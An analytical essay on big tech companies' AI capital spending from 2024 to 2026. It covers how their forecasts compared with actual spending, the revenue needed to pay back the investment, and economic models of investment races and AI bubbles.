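Of the four largest spenders, only Meta began 2024 with a dollar forecast of its capex for the year. Alphabet and Amazon gave figures too in 2025, and Microsoft first gave one for a calendar year in April 2026. The 2026 rows below come from Fitzgerald, and the rest come from the companies' earnings announcements. All figures are in billions of dollars.

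| | First forecast | July | October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 30–37 | 37–40 | 38–40 | 39 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 | 85 | 91–93 | 91 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 100 or more | – | 125 | 128 |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 66–72 | 70–72 | 72 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | |
| Amazon, 2026 | 200 | 220 | 220 | |
| Meta, 2026 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 190 (April) | 175 | 170 | |

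Every forecast except Microsoft's went up. Meta spent more than the top of its first forecast range in both 2024 and 2025, and the bottom of its latest range for 2026 equals the top of its first range for that year.

Fitzgerald's total for the four companies slightly exaggerates the 2026 revision. Using midpoints, it rose by $85 billion between January and October. Microsoft accounts for $30 billion of that, but its January figure of $140 billion was Fitzgerald's own estimate. S&P Global's early count of $495 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft leaves only about $115 billion for Microsoft, so outsiders were plainly guessing. The three companies that had published forecasts raised their combined total from $505 billion to $560 billion, or 11 percent. Microsoft has only lowered its own figure, mostly because of the change in how it classifies leases.

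Analysts' forecasts were less accurate. According to Goldman Sachs, the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 percent, but spending grew by over 50 percent each year. Analysts forecast that five companies would spend $527 billion in 2026, and the total now looks likely to be $770 billion. The table shows how far spending exceeded each set of forecasts, with the analysts' forecasts calculated by applying the 20 percent growth rate to the four largest spenders.

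| Spending above forecast | Companies' first forecasts | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17% (Meta only) | 34% |
| 2025 | about 20% (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta) | 37% |
| 2026, going by October forecasts | 11% (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta) | 46% |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the analysts, who made their forecasts before the companies published theirs. But the analysts' forecasts had already been far too low twice, and this time they were too low by even more.

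Forecasts for a single quarter have been both too low and too high. Microsoft expected to spend about $30 billion from July to September 2025 and spent $34.9 billion. For the same months of 2026, it expected to spend more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion because of supplier delays. Analysts had expected $50.7 billion, according to 陆.

### Were the errors predictable?

The idea that a forward-looking investor's errors should be unpredictable comes from the economist John Muth's 1961 paper *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*. He called expectations rational if they use the available information as well as the best theory would, which means that

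average of (outcome − forecast), given what was known at the time = 0.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko turned this into a simple test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They compared each forecast error with the latest revision of the forecast:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise.

Under rational expectations b is zero, because each revision fully reflects the news that prompted it. A positive b means that forecasters revise in the right direction but by too little. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of American inflation. If capex forecasts had the same b, a revision from $100 billion to $110 billion would be followed, on average, by actual spending of $122 billion.

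They did not conclude that the forecasters were irrational. Their data were averages over many people, and each person may sensibly give limited weight to noisy news. The average then moves too slowly even if nobody makes a mistake. This could explain errors in Wall Street's consensus on capex. It is a weaker explanation for errors in a company's forecast of its own spending, since the company has only one forecast and knows its own plans.

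The companies' forecasts fit a positive b, since spending exceeded them even after they were raised. By July 2024 Meta had raised the midpoint of its forecast for the year by $5 billion, and it spent $0.7 billion more than the new midpoint. By July 2025 Alphabet had raised its forecast by $10 billion and Meta by $6.5 billion, and they spent $6 billion and $3 billion more than their new forecasts. Dividing each excess by the increase that preceded it gives a b of between about 0.1 and 0.6.

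In February 2023, when Meta was cutting costs, it forecast capital spending of $30–33 billion. It lowered the forecast to $27–30 billion in July and spent $28.1 billion, slightly below the new midpoint. Its initial forecast was too high that year, when spending was falling, whereas its forecasts were too low when spending was rising. Slow adjustment fits this pattern better than simple caution, which would have made the forecasts err in the same direction every year, but one year of falling spending is very little evidence.

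The later revisions may also have had causes other than a change in plans. In 2026, the three companies raised their forecasts by $55 billion, and memory prices at Amazon and faster deliveries at Alphabet could explain $35 billion of that. A company can't budget for a price shock before it happens, and buying the same machines a few months earlier is not much of a change in strategy.

Published guidance is also an imperfect measure of what managers believe. Shareholders tend to dislike large capex, so a finance chief may prefer to start with a figure that covers only approved projects and raise it as the board approves more. Guidance would then rise in most years even if managers' private expectations were perfectly accurate. In 2026 Alphabet's commitments for later years grew by far more than its guidance for that year, which suggests that guidance covers only a small part of what the company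 is planning.

The eight forecasts in the table amount to very few independent observations. They come from only three years, and the companies buy from the same suppliers and sell to some of the same labs, so a surprise for one is usually a surprise for all. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low each year, they would be too low in all three years one time in eight.

### Looking ahead with a ruler

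Even if the errors were predictable, the companies could still have been investing according to their forecasts rather than by rule of thumb. Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer studied this combination of predictable errors and forecast-based investment in *Expectations and Investment* (2016), using a long-running Duke University survey of chief financial officers at American companies. When the officers expected higher earnings over the next 12 months, their companies planned to invest more and did invest more. Their expectations helped to explain investment even after allowing for the usual measures, including q.

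But the managers' expectations were not rational in Muth's sense. The managers were too optimistic after a period of strong earnings and too pessimistic after a weak one, as if they were extrapolating from the recent past. Such managers weigh costs against future returns, as q theory says, but they estimate those returns by a rule of thumb.

The hyperscalers' forecasts of their own spending in the boom were too low, but this doesn't contradict the survey, which covered earnings forecasts. The comparable forecasts for AI are of what the data centers will bring in, and most of those haven't been tested yet.

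The companies' growth forecasts do look rather like extrapolation. After AWS grew by 39 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Jassy forecast just over 40 percent for each of the next two years. Azure grew by 48 percent, and Microsoft forecast 49–50 percent for the following quarter. Microsoft's forecast covers only three months, and the company already knows nearly all of its capacity and many of its orders for that period. Amazon's covers more than two years and follows six straight quarters of accelerating growth. If Amazon's managers are like those in the survey, one would expect them to be too optimistic after such a run.

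## The revenue that the spending needs

Whether Amazon's managers are too optimistic depends on how much their data centers have to earn. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple condition for the spending to pay:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capex/L + running costs + r × K.

L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested, and r is the yearly return investors require. The first term spreads the purchase price evenly over the equipment's life. Anyone who knows the spending can use the condition to work out the revenue a sensible investor must have expected.

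Take the $730 billion that the four largest spenders expect to spend in 2026, with a six-year life and a 10 percent return. In the first year,

730/6 + 0.10 × 730 = 122 + 73 = $195 billion,

before running costs. The return is due only on capital that has not yet worn out, so the total falls to $134 billion by the sixth year. A level payment of $168 billion a year would have the same value today. If the machines sat idle for their first year and still became obsolete after six, each of the other five years would have to bring in $212 billion.

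Running costs are harder to estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run. At the same ratio, running costs for the whole $730 billion would be $32 billion a year, excluding salespeople, software and much else. *The 12x Bet on AI*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), uses a gross margin of 60 percent, which in effect sets aside 40 cents of each dollar of revenue for running costs. With that margin, the companies need $195 billion/0.6, or $325 billion, in revenue a year.

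### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to the example ($ billion, before running costs) | Depreciation | Return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 73 | 195 |
| Equipment lasts three years | 243 | 73 | 316 |
| Two-thirds lasts six years, one-third lasts 25 | 91 | 73 | 164 |
| Required return of 5% | 122 | 37 | 158 |
| Required return of 15% | 122 | 110 | 231 |
| Four-year life and 15% return | 183 | 110 | 292 |
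| $460 billion of the spending is for AI | 77 | 46 | 123 |
| $690 billion of the spending is for AI | 115 | 69 | 184 |

The revenue needed depends most on how long the assets last, which nobody knows yet. Tunguz points out that Nvidia wants to release a new chip design every twelve months, which could make older chips obsolete sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* argues, however, that owners can move older chips to less demanding work.

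The revenue needed is also higher than one year's spending implies, because the companies keep spending. If they spent $730 billion every year, after six years they would have $730 billion of depreciation a year and about $2.6 trillion of capital that must earn a return. To cover both, they would need $986 billion a year before running costs, or $1.64 trillion with Tunguz's margin. Under these assumptions, a company with steady spending needs revenue of about 2.25 times its yearly capex.

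### Published estimates

Tunguz's own figure comes from the same condition. In March 2026 he took $431 billion of AI capex, a five-year life and a 5 percent cost of borrowing:

(431/5 + 0.05 × 431)/0.6 = $180 billion a year.

With a three-year life, he got $276 billion. He put actual AI revenue at $35 billion, so revenue would have had to grow fivefold to reach even the lower figure.

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor David Cahn estimates that one year's capex requires $1.5 trillion in revenue. He starts with Nvidia's projected data center revenue, doubles it to include the other costs of the data center, and doubles it again so that the cloud company and the seller of the AI product can earn a combined margin of 50 percent. The revenue is spread over the life of the equipment, so it comes to $250 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. He does not add a separate amount to compensate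 investors for waiting.

Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* reports the bank's estimate that a 10 percent return on all the AI investment expected through 2030 would require $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely. Xebec's *AI will require $2T in annual revenue* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that supporting $500 billion of yearly capital spending would require $2 trillion in revenue a year. According to the investor Roger Montgomery, Bain found a shortfall of about $800 billion even if companies moved all their on-site computing budgets to AI clouds and spent all their productivity savings on AI.

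Bain's figure is four times capex, which amounts to assuming that capex should be a quarter of revenue. At the 2.25 ratio above, the revenue needed would be $1.13 trillion. Amazon and Alphabet spent close to a quarter of their revenue on capex in late 2025, but that reflects past habits, and a business that rents out machines can be profitable while spending a much larger share.

### What customers pay now

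AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Azure had revenue at an annual rate of $133 billion, or $33 billion a quarter, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent, from about $15 billion to $31 billion. The three had combined revenue at an annual rate of about $440 billion, up 55 percent from roughly $283 billion a year earlier.

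The $157 billion increase in revenue should be compared with recent investment, because older machines already produced the rest. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had capex of about $340 billion in 2025. Assuming a six-year life for the machines, a 10 percent return and Tunguz's margin, that spending needs $151 billion of revenue a year. The increase roughly covers this amount, but the comparison is imprecise because some of the revenue came from machines installed in 2026 and some of the 2025 spending went on warehouses.

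The AI labs are growing faster. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Information reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* that OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in a quarter, to $10 billion. At that rate, the two companies together would take in $108 billion a year.

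Adding this to the cloud figure would count the labs' cloud bills twice. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

Sales commissions can also cause double counting. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds and paid them about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic records the full sale as revenue and the commission as a cost. Market totals may now have this problem too, because Synergy Research ranks Anthropic among the ten largest cloud companies, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

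OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 55 percent of Anthropic's current revenue is about $37 billion a year. As a rough correction, subtracting both from the combined $548 billion leaves about $460 billion. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the labs also rent from companies outside the three. Much of that amount pays for ordinary cloud services.

OpenAI's $50 billion in spending is more than its revenue, so investors, not AI users, fund part of it. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that the company is still far from profitable.

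The labs' growth has also become less steady. Anthropic grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Short-term capacity costs the company much more than long contracts do.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported nearly $70 billion in September. The lower figure fits the quarterly accounts better, since a company that takes in $10 billion and grows 50 percent in a quarter should end the quarter at an annual pace of about $49 billion.

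Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. If demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, Anthropic could struggle to pay.

### Ordinary growth would be enough

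If Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft keep spending at their 2026 pace of about $590 billion a year, by 2031 they would need about $1.33 trillion a year in revenue from the equipment they buy. If all of that revenue had to come from their cloud businesses, those businesses would have to grow by 25 percent a year for five years, less than half their current rate. If spending instead levels off in 2027 at the $1.1–1.2 trillion a year that analysts expect for the four companies, the three cloud businesses would have to grow by about 30 percent a year until 2032.

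Few businesses this large have grown so fast for so long, and the investment could easily disappoint. But neither case requires AI to do most human work. Revenue of $1.33 trillion is less than 3 percent of the world's labor income, which Potlogea and Ho put at $50 trillion a year. Much of that revenue would still come from storage, databases and other familiar services.

Cloud companies earn less from a rack than their list prices suggest, because large customers negotiate discounts and not every machine is rented out. At list prices, the $4.5 million rack would bring in $6.6–10.1 million a year if fully rented, so it would pay for itself in under a year. The payback condition requires only $1.4 million a year. If list prices were typical, the roughly $250 billion that the three cloud companies spent on AI in 2025 would bring in at least $370 billion a year, but their cloud revenue rose by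 less than half of that.

### So would a small chance of something much larger

An investor who expects poor ordinary sales could also spend $730 billion for a chance at some of the world's labor income. Suppose success brings a fixed yearly profit for ten years, starting ten years from now, and failure brings nothing. At a 10 percent discount rate, the investment breaks even at these odds.

| Share of labor income kept as profit | Profit a year | Value today if it happens | Chance needed |
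|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 28% |
| 10% | $5 trillion | $13 trillion | 5.6% |
| 25% | $12.5 trillion | $33 trillion | 2.2% |

These required odds are probably too low, because one year's spending is unlikely to be enough. If success takes ten years of spending at the same rate, the chance needed in the middle row rises to 38 percent. If ordinary sales cover four-fifths of that ten-year cost, it falls to about 8 percent. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the chance needed in the middle row is 18 percent even for a single year's spending.

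A manager who expects solid cloud growth can therefore approve the same budget as one who expects a weak market with a small chance of an enormous payoff. A manager who gives some weight to both views can approve it most easily.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer managers' beliefs about AI from their companies' capital spending. In their model, companies buy capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover wear and the required return. The best amount of capital is then proportional to productivity, so the growth of the capital stock shows how much managers think AI's productivity has grown.

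They start with the $155 billion that five companies spent in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, that spending would maintain a stock of $620 billion. They put the companies' total spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, partly from their own estimates. The new stock, as a multiple of the old one, is

(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.7.

The 0.75 is the part of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 covers the new stock plus three years of replacements. So managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold. That alone would add a total of about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, far short of full automation. The result doesn't depend on the required return, which cancels out.

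The estimate does depend on assuming that managers are reacting to a jump that has already happened. In the same model, the chance of a future jump also makes capital worth buying. If productivity will rise by a factor J next year with probability p, the best capital stock is multiplied by

(1 − p + p × J^(2/3))^1.5.

Setting this equal to 2.7 shows that a 34 percent chance of a sevenfold jump, or a 14 percent chance of a 22-fold jump, would justify the same capital with no productivity gain so far. The 22-fold jump is about the size that Wachter and Wachter calculate from the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has described AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They acknowledge that if companies were already investing for later jumps, the first jump must have been smaller.

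Their paper also notes that investment has sped up, although with standard adjustment costs a single piece of good news should make it jump and then slow down. Several pieces of good news in a row could explain this, as could long waits for chips and power.

### Spending to keep up with rivals

A company can also pass the payback test by protecting revenue it already has. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on new capacity that attracts no new customers but prevents the loss of $50 billion a year in sales. With a six-year life, a 10 percent return and Tunguz's margin, the investment is worthwhile if it protects at least $44 billion a year in sales. If three rivals each do this, they spend $300 billion in total and keep the same customers. Wang and Chen call this kind of spending defensive and warn that it can still destroy value.

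The textbook model of a contest shows how large such spending can get. Suppose n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each company's best choice is to spend

V × (n − 1)/n².

If four companies compete for a prize worth $1 trillion, each spends $188 billion, for a total of $750 billion. At a 10 percent discount rate, profits of $100 billion a year forever would be worth $1 trillion, and those annual profits equal only 0.2 percent of world labor income. Each company is fully forward-looking and expects a net gain of $62 billion. With only two companies, total spending would fall to $500 billion for the same prize.

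*The AI investment race* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, presents a more detailed model of this kind. Companies in the model compete for a few dominant positions and commit too much capital, partly to gain a head start. With figures from company accounts and published deals, the model puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price. If those ratios applied to the four companies' $730 billion, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion or $240 billion. The model also implies that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that debt makes a bust more likely.

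Rivals can also shorten the useful life of each other's equipment. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), an AI model's profitability depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is, so one company's investment reduces the value of what the others already own. This has the same effect as a lower L in the payback condition. If competition cut useful lives from six years to three, the revenue needed for one year's spending would rise from $195 billion to $316 billion. A company that stopped investing would still see its existing equipment lose value.

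*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) reaches a more extreme result. If returns rise steeply enough with an AI model's ability, companies invest as much as they can, and the investment doesn't pay off for most of them. Their spending would then depend on their cash flow and ability to borrow, as it would under a rule of thumb, even though they chose it based on expected future returns.

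Competition doesn't always raise investment. Wachter and Wachter point out that companies trying to preserve monopoly power would invest less, and so would cautious managers. They also repeat their calculation assuming each company expects to be the only survivor. The productivity gain needed to justify its spending then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so even a company that expected to outlast its rivals would need to be optimistic about the technology.

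GATE implies that the world spends too little on AI, since its planner would have spent about 50 times the actual amount in 2025. In race models such as the one from the Bank for International Settlements, companies already spend too much. Both kinds of model assume forward-looking investors, and much of the difference in their results comes from their assumptions about how large the payoff is and who receives it.

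Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, questions whether spending has a single right level. In his model, AI capital shifts income toward its owners, who save much of it. Their saving lowers interest rates over time, which makes more capital affordable. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital, and both are consistent with rational investors.

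Caballero's view of how the economy gets from the low level to the high one changed during 2026. In the January version, high share prices were rational but lasted only as long as investors collectively believed in them. In the June version, rational investors starting from the low level stay there, and only a temporary overvaluation gets the economy to the high one. Caballero adds in a revised summary that the economy returns to the low level if optimism fades before capital reaches a certain threshold. If optimism fades later, share prices fall but the capital remains, and workers end up with higher wages.

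On this account, a company could be wrong about its own returns and still leave the economy better off. Railways are an imperfect comparison for AI, because their track outlasted the investors who overpaid for it, while most AI spending goes on machines that may last six years. After a correction, that capital would remain only if its owners still thought it worth replacing.
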